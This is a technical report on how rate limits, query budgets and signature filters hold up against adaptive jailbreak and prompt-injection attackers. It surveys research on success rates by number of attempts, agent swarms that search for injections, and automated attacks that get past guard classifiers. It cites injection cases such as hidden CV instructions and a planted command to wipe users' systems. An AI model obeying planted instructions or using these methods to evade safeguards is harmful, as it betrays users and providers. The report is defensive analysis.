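# Rate limits, interaction budgets and signature filters as defenses against adaptive prompt attackers

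## What do rate limits, interaction budgets and signature filters do, and against whom?

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, and some people try to get around the refusals. Rate limits and interaction budgets restrict how often these people can try, and signature filters block attacks that somebody has already used. These defenses leave the model unchanged, whereas most research on the problem tries to make the model itself harder to fool.

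A bank card that locks after three wrong PINs uses the same idea. The lock works because only one of the ten thousand possible codes is right. With prompts, nobody knows in advance how many an attacker could try or how many of those would succeed, and the effectiveness of a limit depends heavily on both numbers.

### The attacks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it should refuse. For example, if a model's developers trained it not to swear, a user who gets it to swear by asking for a foul-mouthed pirate's lines has jailbroken it, though harmlessly.

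Prompt injection exploits a different weakness. An application often puts its developer's instructions and somebody else's text into a single prompt, and the model has no firm way to tell the two apart. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. This injection is indirect because the candidate never touches the recruiter's system. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instruction in, as in IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, where the user of a translation app tells it to ignore its directions and print a taunt.

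The terms for these attacks are not settled. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, groups jailbreaks and direct injections as "direct prompting attacks" because in both the attacker is the system's own user. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, had objected to an earlier NIST edition that classified jailbreaking as prompt injection. Here "prompt injection" on its own means the indirect kind, in which a third party plants instructions in material the model reads.

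Whether a cap on an account counts an attacker's attempts depends on who sends the query (one input to the defended system and any reply). A jailbreaker needs what NIST calls query access, and each attempt counts against the jailbreaker's own account. An injector needs "resource control", the ability to change a document or web page that the model will read. For example, a doctored CV reaches the model in a query that the recruiter sends, so a cap on the injector's account counts only the attempts made while testing the attack beforehand.

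An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to how the defense handled earlier attempts. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke twelve published defenses this way. They describe most such attacks as a loop in which the attacker tries some prompts, sees how the system reacts, and uses the reaction to write better ones. A person or a program can run the loop. They assume the attacker has plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defense can be broken at all, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day is not secure in the cryptographic sense.

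No test is needed to show that a rate limit fails by that standard. The argument for using one is economic. A rate limit can also make use of the traces that an attacker's repeated attempts leave. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so failed calls to an application's tools could reveal an attack in its early stages.

### Three defenses and where they sit

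A rate limit caps how many queries one account, key or network address can send in a given period. At 20 queries an hour, an attack that needs 400 tries takes about 20 hours from one account.

An interaction budget caps how much an identity can do in total before it loses access, and waiting does not refill it. The provider can count queries, conversation turns or flags, which a filter or monitor records when it judges a query or reply suspicious. If an account closes at the third flag, an attacker can learn from two detected failures before the third ends the search for a working prompt.

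A signature filter blocks inputs that match or resemble attacks already observed. It doesn't limit how many times an attacker can try, but it reduces the supply of attacks that still work. Filters differ in how literal the match must be. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) built several filters from a handful of observed jailbreaks. One used regular expressions, which are patterns of characters. For another, they retrained a guard model, a separate model that classifies inputs or outputs as allowed or not. David C is wary of the more literal filters because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase a blocked sentence.

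MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and countermeasures that the American non-profit MITRE keeps up to date, places blocklists and guard models between the users, the tools and the model. With the caps added, a request takes roughly this path:

1. The request arrives under an account or key. A gateway checks the rate limit and what remains of the budget. Nothing has examined the text yet.
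2. The signature filter compares the text with known attacks, and a guard model may judge it as well. Where the application reads documents or web pages, these checks have to cover them too, or they will miss injections.
3. The model answers or refuses.
4. A guard model may check the reply before the user sees it. This step can be slow or expensive, and it fits badly with showing the reply as the model writes it. Peng and colleagues assume that providers detect harmful replies only after sending them.
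5. Later, a stateful monitor may go through the logs. Such a monitor judges a query together with earlier ones, possibly from other accounts. Its flags count against the budget at step 1, and the attacks it turns up supply new signatures for step 2.

A signature filter can only block attacks that somebody has noticed and added to it, so it needs both monitoring and updates. The updates are easy to neglect. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists real-time monitors among "system-level" safeguards and the rapid repair of weaknesses under "maintenance".

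### What MITRE recommends

MITRE's entry on limiting the volume and rate of queries, last revised in July 2026, advises providers to apply limits by user, key, customer organisation, device or other authenticated identity, and to combine short-term caps with longer-term quotas. In this report's terms, the caps are rate limits and the quotas are close to interaction budgets. According to MITRE, these limits increase the time and cost for an attacker to refine hostile inputs, learn how the system behaves or check that an attack works, but the entry gives no figure for the increase.

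MITRE also warns in the entry that attackers may spread their requests out, rotate accounts or use stolen credentials, and tells providers to watch for all of these. Limits may not help at all against an attack that needs few requests or runs against an offline model. An older wording, preserved in CIRCL's *MITRE ATLAS Course of Action*, was one sentence telling providers to limit the number and rate of a user's queries. On the related problem of stealing a model's inner workings through queries, NIST says more bluntly that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around query limits, so defenders should use them with caution.

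### An early budget: Bing Chat

Microsoft imposed a cap of this kind in February 2023, for reasons that had little to do with attackers. A week after it opened a preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot attached to its search engine, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft said this happened because long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes adopted users' tone.

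Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced a cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic with the earlier conversation cleared.

Microsoft's own figures suggested that the caps would affect few users, since the vast majority found their answers within 5 turns and only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 or more messages. Five days later, in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, Microsoft acknowledged requests for longer chats and raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. It then added a counter so that users could see how close they were to the limit. The limits rose to 10 and 120 in March, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*, and to 30 and 300 by June, according to Okemwa's *Bing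 Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). In January 2024 Microsoft dropped the daily cap from the free version, by then named Copilot, though a vice-president said that the company still watched for scraping and other "inauthentic behavior" (quoted in MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit*, 2024).

The cap was a weak barrier to attackers. A user could open a new session at once, so the five-turn limit only took away the accumulated conversation, though it would still have stopped any attack that needed a sixth turn in the same conversation. The daily allowance renewed the next day, which makes it closer to a slow rate limit than to a true budget. Microsoft's posts don't give the number of provoked replies before and after the cap, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The drawbacks for ordinary users were apparent within a week.

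### Finding an attack and using it again

An attacker has to find an attack only once, and each use after that usually takes much less effort. Rate limits and interaction budgets mainly make attacks harder to find, while signature filters make them harder to reuse.

Suppose an attack takes 400 queries to find and one query to use. Finding it and using it a thousand times then takes 1,400 queries. A rate limit slows the 400-query search but hardly affects a buyer who uses the finished attack once. A budget of 100 queries per account forces the searcher to use four accounts instead of one, which adds three times the identity cost (the money, time or exposure needed to get one more usable account).

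Now add a signature filter that learns to recognize the attack after every 50 uses. In general, if finding costs F, each use costs r, and each rewording that gets past the updated filter costs W, then N uses with a new signature after every k of them cost

F + (N/k − 1)·W + N·r.

To use the attack a thousand times, the attacker needs 20 versions, which means 19 rewordings. If each rewording takes as many queries as the original search, the total rises from 1,400 queries to 9,000. If each takes five queries, the total rises only to 1,495, and the filter has almost no effect. The value of a signature filter therefore depends heavily on W, the number of queries per rewording, which in turn depends on how broadly the filter generalizes from the attacks it has seen.

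Universality and transfer further reduce the effort an attack takes. A universal attack works across many different harmful requests, so the effort of finding it is spread over more uses. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a target other than the one it was developed on. If it transfers well, the attacker can search for it on a system where the defender isn't counting attempts.

### Four attackers

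Whether 9,000 queries is a lot depends on the attacker. Four rough types cover most attackers, though real people will fall between them.

The curious novice copies a prompt from a forum, tries it a few times on an ordinary account and loses interest. Making working prompts harder to find doesn't affect this person, because somebody else has already found one. The natural defense is a signature filter, which looks for known prompts.

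The skilled individual reads the research, writes new attacks and is patient, but has only a few accounts and limited time. In theory, rate limits and interaction budgets work best against this attacker, but they work less well when the attack is a prompt injection. MITRE records that in July 2025 someone with the GitHub name lkmanka58 slipped a prompt into Amazon's Q extension for programmers, telling the assistant to wipe users' systems. A syntax error kept it from running. If it had run, it would have run on the victims' machines, so a cap on the attacker's account would not have limited it.

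A criminal group selling attacks can spread the cost of finding one over all its customers, and it treats new or stolen accounts as a business expense. But it cannot easily absorb the loss when an attack stops working a day after the sale.

A well-funded organisation, such as a state intelligence service, can hire specialists, rehearse attacks on its own hardware and wait. It may need an attack to work only once. Such groups already use language models in their operations. MITRE lists LAMEHUG, malware that investigators attribute to the Russian state-backed group APT28 and that used a language model to generate its commands on infected machines. MITRE mentions no jailbreak in that case, but it shows that such groups use these services.

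### Counting errors and successes

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless queries or conversations that a defense wrongly flags or blocks. If a filter flags 5 of every 1,000 harmless queries, its rate is 0.5%, and someone who sends 1,000 harmless queries over a few months will collect about five flags on average. If the provider closes accounts at the third flag, and the errors fall at random, roughly seven in eight such users will lose their accounts. The provider can pay people to review flags. It can also let flags expire or raise the budget, but both give an attacker more attempts. This is why Peng and colleagues measured how often their filters refused harmless queries, taken from a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, as well as how often they stopped attacks.

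The attack success rate is the share of targets on which an attack works, and it means little without the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a tester picks ten harmful requests and gives an attacker one attempt at each. If two succeed, the rate is 20%. With up to ten attempts at each, the same attacker might succeed on five against the same model, which raises the rate to 50%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards around half the time when they had 10 attempts. A strict cap on attempts would help a lot if those attackers would succeed only 5% of the time with a single attempt, but if they would succeed 45% of the time, it would hardly justify the inconvenience to customers.

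## How many tries does an attack need?

Whether a cap of 10 tries stops an attacker depends on how likely each try is to work. Suppose an attacker is after one target, such as a model's answer to one particular harmful request, and each try succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k tries is therefore

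1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose an attacker gets k tries, each with an independent probability p of success. If k·p is much smaller than 1, the chance that at least one try succeeds is roughly k·p, so halving the cap on tries roughly halves that chance. If k·p is 3 or more, the chance is at least 95%, and lowering the cap slightly makes little difference. For example, when p is 1%, the attacker's chance is just under 10% with a cap of 10 tries and about 95% with a cap of 300.

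### Easy and hard targets

Two models can look identical when a tester tries each target once, yet behave very differently under a cap. Say that for one model every target has p = 1.09%. For the other, a tenth of the targets have p = 10% and the rest have p = 0.1%, which also averages 1.09%. The formula then gives these success rates:

| Tries allowed per target | All targets at 1.09% | A tenth at 10%, the rest at 0.1% |
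|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 67% | 19% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 67% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

In the mixed case, nearly all the easy targets have fallen after 100 tries, and the remaining targets take about 1,000 tries each on average. Lowering the cap from 100 to 10 cuts the success rate from 67% to 10% when all targets are equal, but only from 19% to 7% when they are mixed. About two-thirds of the easy targets still fall within 10 tries, and they make up most of that 7%. A cap low enough to protect the easy targets would be intolerable for ordinary users, so the provider has to fix the model or its filters instead.

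### Best-of-N jailbreaking

The best-known measurements of success over thousands of tries come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, by Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024). They sent each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, up to 10,000 times, with small random changes to the text each time, and stopped when the model gave a harmful answer. The method does not use refusals to choose later changes, so its tries are close to the independent ones in the formula.

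Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when each was asked once in plain form, to 41% when up to 100 altered copies of each were tried, and to 78% with up to 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% within 100 copies, at a cost of about $9, and 89% within 10,000. On the Claude and GPT models, 53–71% of the successes came in the first 100 tries, compared with 22–30% on the Gemini models. A cap of 100 tries would therefore have prevented roughly three-quarters of the successes on the Gemini models, but less than half on the Claude and GPT models.

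Hughes and colleagues found that the success rates roughly fitted the curve

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b),

where ASR is the attack success rate as a fraction, N is the number of tries, and the logarithm is natural. The constant a fixes the success rate at one try, and b fixes how fast it climbs. This is a power law, meaning that every tenfold increase in N multiplies −log(ASR) by the same factor. A curve of this form through Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures at 100 and 10,000 tries has a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28, and it gives about 18% at 10 tries. On that curve, a provider who cut the cap a thousandfold, from 10,000 to 10, would reduce success only from 78% to 18%.

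The power-law fit is puzzling because, for a single request, −log of the success rate after many tries is close to (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the Best-of-N data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found that each individual request does behave exponentially. The power law appears only in the average over requests. It has the same cause as the slow climb in the mixed column above, but with a range of difficulties instead of two.

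They also proved, under mild assumptions, that the average follows a power law with exponent b at large k only if the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b − 1). With b at 0.28, the density rises steeply as p approaches zero, so many requests are very hard to break. Llama 3 8B had no such group of hard requests. Every request succeeded within the allowed tries, and the attack success rate rose faster than a power law.

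If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a cap on tries mostly blocks the harder requests and lets the easier ones through. With 10 tries, requests with a per-try success rate p above 30% almost always succeed, and those with p below 1% usually fail. With 100 tries the boundaries are 3% and 0.1%, and with 10,000 they are 0.03% and 0.001%. A provider choosing a cap therefore needs to know how p varies across requests, because the average is a poor guide to how many the cap will block.

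### Is it really a power law?

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent is not fixed. He attacked five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with up to 400 harmful prompts, using up to 10,000 altered copies of each prompt on some models. The share of prompts for which no copy had yet succeeded shrank ever faster, and its local exponent, the equivalent of b at a given number of tries, rose from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 at several hundred. Biroli explains this with a model in which difficulty follows a log-normal distribution across prompts, so that extremely hard prompts are rarer than a power law requires.

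Other researchers reported that the curve eventually turns exponential. Biroli attributes this to the size of the test set. After enough tries, only the hardest of the 400 prompts still affects the curve, and a single prompt always follows the exponential formula. With more prompts, the curve turns exponential later.

His curve also predicted better than a power law. Fitted to the first 100 tries, it predicted the share of surviving prompts at up to 10,000 tries to within a factor of about 1.2. A power law fitted to the same data was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and on which program judged the answers.

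Most of the experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker cannot do, though a smaller test with altered characters gave the same pattern. The main judging program also labeled far too many answers harmful, and human reviewers agreed with only 14% of its harmful labels in one audit. They agreed with 79% of the harmful labels from a stricter program, and the drifting exponent appeared with that program too. The shape of the curve therefore looks more reliable than the success rates.

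The dispute hardly matters for a cap of 10 or 100 tries, because a provider can measure success at those numbers directly. It matters much more at 10,000, because if the exponent rises, a power law fitted to 100 tries will make the model look safer than it is. Hughes and colleagues had seen a hint of this when they used results from 1,000 tries to forecast success at 10,000. Their forecasts for text were off by only 4.4 percentage points on average, but they were too low for the models that attacks broke most often.

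### Attackers who learn between tries

Random variation is a poor substitute for an adaptive attacker, whose tenth try should be better than the first. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another and themselves on 21 office-style tasks, such as assessing a vendor or drafting replies to support tickets. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds and saw the earlier replies, while the defending model started afresh each round.

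Over 945 such contests, attackers had succeeded in 0.3% after one round, 3.7% after three, 5.1% after five, 9.0% after ten and 11.4% after fifteen, and the rate was still rising. (By defender, the fifteen-round figures range from 7.9% to 16.8%; Jain and colleagues gave 8.3% to 19.0% in their conference abstract.) If the chance of success had stayed at 0.3% in every round, attackers would have won less than 5% of contests after fifteen rounds, and differences in difficulty between contests would only have lowered that. The 0.3% is based on only three successes, but a direct test also suggests that attackers learn from earlier tries. With 15 tries each, attackers who could see their history won 13 of 36 contests, while those who couldn't won none.

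Some tasks were also much easier to attack than others. No attack succeeded on six of the 21 tasks, while two tasks accounted for 17 of the 25 contests that Opus lost as defender. One of those two required Opus to keep a previous user's password secret.

### Google DeepMind's agent swarm

In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much larger search for prompt injection attacks in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They built 100 synthetic scenarios in which a model uses software tools to carry out a user's task. In one, the model books a tutoring session, and the attacker plants text in the booking tool's reply to make the model record made-up vital signs in a health tracker. An attack counts only if the model calls the right tool with almost exactly the right details. The planted goals are mostly harmless in themselves, so a model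 has to ignore instructions from the wrong source to pass, even when it sees no harm in following them.

Sixteen agents, in eight teams of two, worked on each scenario. They posted notes to one another and could look up the best attempts so far. Each agent could test 20 candidates, for a total of at most 320. With Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker, the defending models resisted in these shares of scenarios:

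| Defending model | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted up to 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

A cap of 150 queries would have made a real difference for Gemini 4 Argon and almost none for the last four models. The attackers' success rate against Argon rose from 13% to 34% when the number of queries slightly more than doubled. With a constant chance of success per query, it would have reached about 26%, so the later queries seem to have been more productive, although 100 scenarios is a small sample. Kurakin and colleagues noticed that after trying the strategies supplied at the start, the Argon agents consulted the list of best attempts more often than weaker attackers did and converged sooner on the promising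 ones.

The attacking model mattered as much as the number of queries. When Argon was defending, three weaker Gemini models broke none of the 100 scenarios within 150 queries, while Argon itself broke 13. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the weaker attackers succeeded in 23–27% of scenarios and Argon in 66%. A provider that set a query cap by testing with the weaker models would have needed to revisit it as soon as attackers could use Argon.

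The agents also did better when they could reuse strategies that had worked on other targets. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Argon started with no list of strategies and succeeded in 65% of scenarios within 150 queries. When it could save each successful strategy for later scenarios, it succeeded in 95%. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, the same change raised its success rate from 9% to 39%. A limit that resets for each new target doesn't erase the saved strategies.

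However, real limits usually apply per account, which makes them tighter than the per-scenario limits in these experiments. The swarm could send up to 150 queries for each of 100 scenarios, or 15,000 in total. A single account limited to 150 queries would have run out after the first hard scenario.

The researchers had also switched off the safety classifiers and other outer defenses around the Gemini models, so the table shows how well those models resist on their own. In a deployed product, some of the 320 queries might have raised flags and got the account closed. In a separate test with Google's outer defenses on and GLM-5.3 attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash, the swarm broke 6 of 80 scenarios from an older benchmark within 25 queries. The scenarios, the attacker and the number of queries all differed, so this test doesn't show how much the outer defenses contributed.

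### Caps of 5 to 100 tries

Some attacks need far fewer queries. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a jailbreak program that scores each reply on several qualities and uses the scores to decide what to change. Against five small open models, it succeeded on an average of 84.4% of 100 harmful requests within 10 queries and 86.8% within 40. A cap of 10 to 40 queries would have prevented few of these successes.

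The cap mattered more against Claude Haiku 5.5. The program succeeded on 14% of requests within 5 queries, 19% within 10 and 31% within 40. TAP, an earlier automated attack, succeeded on 15% within 10 queries, about the same as the new program within 5, so the improved method roughly offset halving the cap. Haiku is one of Anthropic's lighter models, and Tan and colleagues didn't test any flagship model.

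Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026), in *ContextualJailbreak*, found a similar split among open models. They tested their search on 50 harmful requests. With gpt-oss:120B, it got nearly complete harmful answers to 40% of the requests within 10 attempts, 74% within 50 and 90% within 100. With Qwen3-8B, it got them to all 50 requests within 10 attempts. They concluded that limiting attempts can help stronger models considerably but does little for weaker ones.

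### Success by attempt in system cards

Developers sometimes publish such figures in the system cards that accompany new models. VentureBeat reported some from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, prompt injections succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. With safeguards, the success rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

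In the computer-use tests, many scenarios must have been much harder than the average, and some much easier. If every scenario had offered the same 17.8% chance per attempt, success would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. A cap on attempts would help with the hard scenarios, but a single attempt succeeded in more than a sixth of cases.

Later figures are harder to translate into a cap on attempts. According to Digital Applied (2026), which summarized the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, adaptive injections in coding tasks succeeded at a rate of 0.41%, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. It is unclear from the summary whether 0.41% is a share of attempts or of scenarios. An attacker with 200 attempts almost always fails if it is a share of scenarios, but succeeds 56% of the time if it is a share of attempts and all scenarios are equally hard. Anthropic also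 reported that Mythos 5, Fable 5's sibling, had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but defenders can't derive a cap from a ranking.

### Capping turns and capping restarts

The first limits on Bing Chat capped the turns in one conversation but let users start another immediately. A provider could instead allow long conversations but limit how many a user can start. The choice matters because some jailbreaks build up over a series of innocent-looking turns, while others depend on abandoning a failed conversation and starting a new one.

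Comparisons of long and short attacks can overstate the effect of conversation, because longer attacks also make more queries. *AutoAdv* (2025), for instance, reports a success rate of 86% for five-turn attacks and 35% for single-turn ones. If the 35% refers to one try, at least one of five independent single-turn tries would succeed 88% of the time against equally hard targets. Real targets vary in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, and the conversation may well add something, but the two percentages alone can't show how much.

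An attacker can also pack a conversation into a single query, which a turn cap would count as one turn. *M2S* (2025) presents methods for turning multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts. In the attacks of Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, the attacker submits an invented dialogue, including the model's supposed earlier answers, in one call.

A provider can make this harder by accepting only conversations that took place on its own servers. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues tested something close to that by pasting the same dialogues into a single user message. The share of requests that drew a fully harmful answer fell from 90% to 29%, averaged over four models. With a slightly lower threshold for harm, the share fell only from 97.5% to 73.5%. The search had developed the attacks as dialogues, so an attacker who optimized for a single message from the start might do better.

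Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, come closest to testing restarts. They ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests, once with each attack's original settings and up to 50 interactions, and once with no restarts, at most three retries per turn and at most 10 interactions. These are the success rates against GPT-5, counting only answers that three automated judges all accepted as harmful:

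| Attack | Original settings, up to 50 interactions | No restarts, up to 10 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| XTeaming | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Chain of Attack | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 12.0% | 7.6% |

Crescendo, which builds up slowly within a conversation, lost almost no effectiveness. XTeaming, which normally restarts with a new strategy when one fails, and ActorBreaker, which switches to a different framing, both lost a good deal. This suggests that restarts are worth limiting, but the experiment changed several limits at once, so the drop may be due as much to the smaller total budget. A restart limit might also have to be very strict, because when Zhang and colleagues reran Crescendo's prompts with random variation, combined with XTeaming's rules for retrying, most of the gain came within the first few runs.

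Jain and colleagues tested more directly whether a fresh start helps the attacker, by letting the defending model remember earlier rounds. With its instructions unchanged, the attacker won 17 of 54 contests, down from 31. When they also told the attacker that the model would remember, the attacker won 8. In these tasks, an attacker forced to stay in one conversation did worse, the opposite of what one would expect from Crescendo.

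However, the drop from 31 to 17 came almost entirely from one of the three tasks. Memory cut the attacker's wins from 13 of 18 to 1 when the model had to extract action items from meeting notes. Wins fell only from 13 to 11 when it had to keep a password secret, and stayed at 5 when it had to judge a research paper. Until someone tests more tasks, a provider has little basis for preferring one kind of cap over another. A budget that counts every query across all of an account's conversations at least limits both long attacks and repeated ones.

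## How much does each reply teach the attacker?

A PIN lock reveals only whether the whole code is right, so a thief guessing among 10,000 possible codes needs about 5,000 tries on average. If a second lock also lit up each correct digit, the thief could enter 0000, 1111 and so on, and would have the code within ten tries. A cap of 100 tries would stop 99% of thieves at the first lock but none at the second.

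How well a query budget protects a language model likewise depends on how much the attacker learns from each reply. An attacker who learns very little may fail with 100 queries, but a few dozen may be enough if each reply shows how to improve the next prompt.

### Four kinds of reply

An attacker who gets a bare refusal learns only that the model or a filter rejected the request. A full answer is more informative, because its wording can show which part of the request was a problem or how much help the model would give.

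Some services also return token probabilities. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next one. An attacker can use these numbers to see that a refusal has become less likely even while the model is still refusing. Visible reasoning, the text that some models write before they answer, can even reveal the rule the model is applying.

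Information theory measures in bits how much a reply teaches the attacker. One bit is the information in a yes/no answer when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A reply that shows only whether the model refused carries at most one bit on average, and often much less. For example, if the attacker was already 99% sure of a refusal, the reply carries only 0.08 bits on average.

### Bits and queries

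Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, proposed a formula that links the two. Let T be the property the attacker wants to know, such as whether an attack succeeds or what a developer's hidden instructions contain, and let Z be everything the attacker sees in one reply. The mutual information I(Z;T) is the average number of bits by which Z reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T. According to Kaneko and Baldwin, an attacker who tolerates a probability ε of error needs at least

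N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

queries. Doubling the bits per reply would halve this minimum, while cutting the tolerated error from 1% to 0.01% would only double it.

The researchers tested the idea on seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, with up to 2,000 queries per attack. The attacks included jailbreaks and attempts to extract hidden instructions or recover text that the researchers had made the model forget. They took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only answers, about a hundred when the attacker also saw token probabilities, and a few dozen with the full reasoning. Based on those figures, a cap of 200 queries would stop a typical attack on a model that showed only answers, but not a typical attack on a model that showed its reasoning.

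The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the effect. Its results section reports that seeing both probabilities and reasoning cuts the number of queries an attacker needs roughly tenfold, but its conclusion reports that the median for a jailbreak falls from thousands of queries to tens.

The information in the replies helped only attacks that adapted to it. For two adaptive attack programs, the average slope of the number of queries against the estimated bits, both on logarithmic scales, was between −0.97 and −1.03, depending on the model. A slope of −1 means that the number of queries halves when the number of bits doubles. For an attack that kept rewording the request, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26.

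### Does the theorem hold?

The formula is wrong as a lower bound. If a yes/no property has even odds and the reply always reports it correctly, the reply carries one bit, and a single query determines the property with no chance of error. Yet the formula requires at least ten queries for an error probability of one in a thousand.

One step of the proof is wrong. The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result relating the uncertainty that remains after the replies to the chance of a wrong guess. It implies that the replies must supply the attacker's initial uncertainty minus the uncertainty that the tolerated error allows to remain. Kaneko and Baldwin show that this remaining uncertainty is at most log₂(1/ε), but then treat log₂(1/ε) as the amount the replies must supply. For a yes/no property, the initial uncertainty is at most one bit, so the inequality never requires more than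 1/I queries, however small the error.

They also derive a version for a property with K equally likely values:

N ≥ [(1 − ε)·log₂K − 1] / I(Z;T).

This bound follows from Fano's inequality, but its right-hand side is negative when K is 2, so it sets no minimum number of queries for learning a yes/no property such as whether a jailbreak succeeds. To identify a hidden instruction that could be any of 2^1000 texts, with a 1% error rate, an attacker needs at least 989/I queries. The headline formula gives a minimum of 6.6/I, which is correct in that case but about 150 times lower, so it is not much use.

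A factor of log(1/ε) does belong in problems where replies are unreliable. Suppose each reply misreports a yes/no property 10% of the time. If the attacker repeats the query and takes the majority answer, the chance of error shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of repeats, and nine repeats bring it below one in a thousand. The formula gives 19, because each reply carries only 0.53 bits of information. The appendix analyzes a test for such noisy replies, but it wrongly equates mutual information with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the replies look when the property is true and when it is false. In this example the divergence is about 2.5 bits.

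A more basic difficulty is that finding a prompt that works, which is usually the jailbreaker's goal, is a different task from identifying a property. An attacker can succeed by luck. If nine prompts in ten work, three independent tries all fail only once in a thousand, yet the formula requires more than 20. An attacker could also learn exactly how a filter decides and still find no prompt that gets past it. The logarithm doesn't imply that the attacker learns anything, either. If independent tries each succeed with a small probability p, an attacker who ignores every reply needs about ln(1/ε)/p tries to reduce the chance that they all fail to ε.

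In these experiments, two adaptive programs did need about half as many queries when the estimated information doubled. The estimates came from a small language model trained for the purpose, and a jailbreak counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the reply, whether or not the reply would have helped anyone. The researchers got GPT-4o mini and the OLMo models to write out their reasoning by asking them to think step by step, which may have changed how the models behaved as well as what the attacker saw. The ranking of the kinds of reply is believable, but a provider shouldn't use the numbers to set a cap.

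### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

A guard model that reveals only whether it flagged a query gives the attacker one bit per query, which is close to the least feedback possible. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues) showed that this is enough for an attacker who can send enough queries. The researchers built an automated attack that uses only this feedback and ran it against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the guard models protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5, and against the classifier that screens inputs to GPT-5.

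| | Anthropic's classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of those queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with it | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 queries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The scores come from a rubric that looks for specific technical details in answers to questions about biological misuse. None of these questions were used to develop the attack. Basic prompting for fuller answers raised the average against Anthropic's classifiers to 68%. The averages leave out empty replies, so they overstate what a single query would yield. The two companies' figures come from different sets of questions.

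People competing for up to $15,000 had spent about 3,700 hours attacking an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers. In more than 300,000 chats, they found one universal jailbreak. The automated search sent about twice as many queries as there were chats, and each query cost a twentieth of a cent.

However, the $330 covers only the queries. Davies and colleagues spent months developing the method, and to get past the model's own refusals they relied on a jailbreak found by people. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help.

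The attack also ran on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated flags would probably have led to bans on ordinary accounts. The experiment therefore gives the price of a search with no interaction budget. Under a rate limit of 20 queries an hour, one account would need nearly four years to send 660,000 queries.

Davies and colleagues conclude that defenses which judge one interaction at a time are unlikely to stop the attack on their own. They recommend adding "batch-level monitoring", a form of stateful monitoring. UK AISI reports that both companies have since developed countermeasures specific to this attack.

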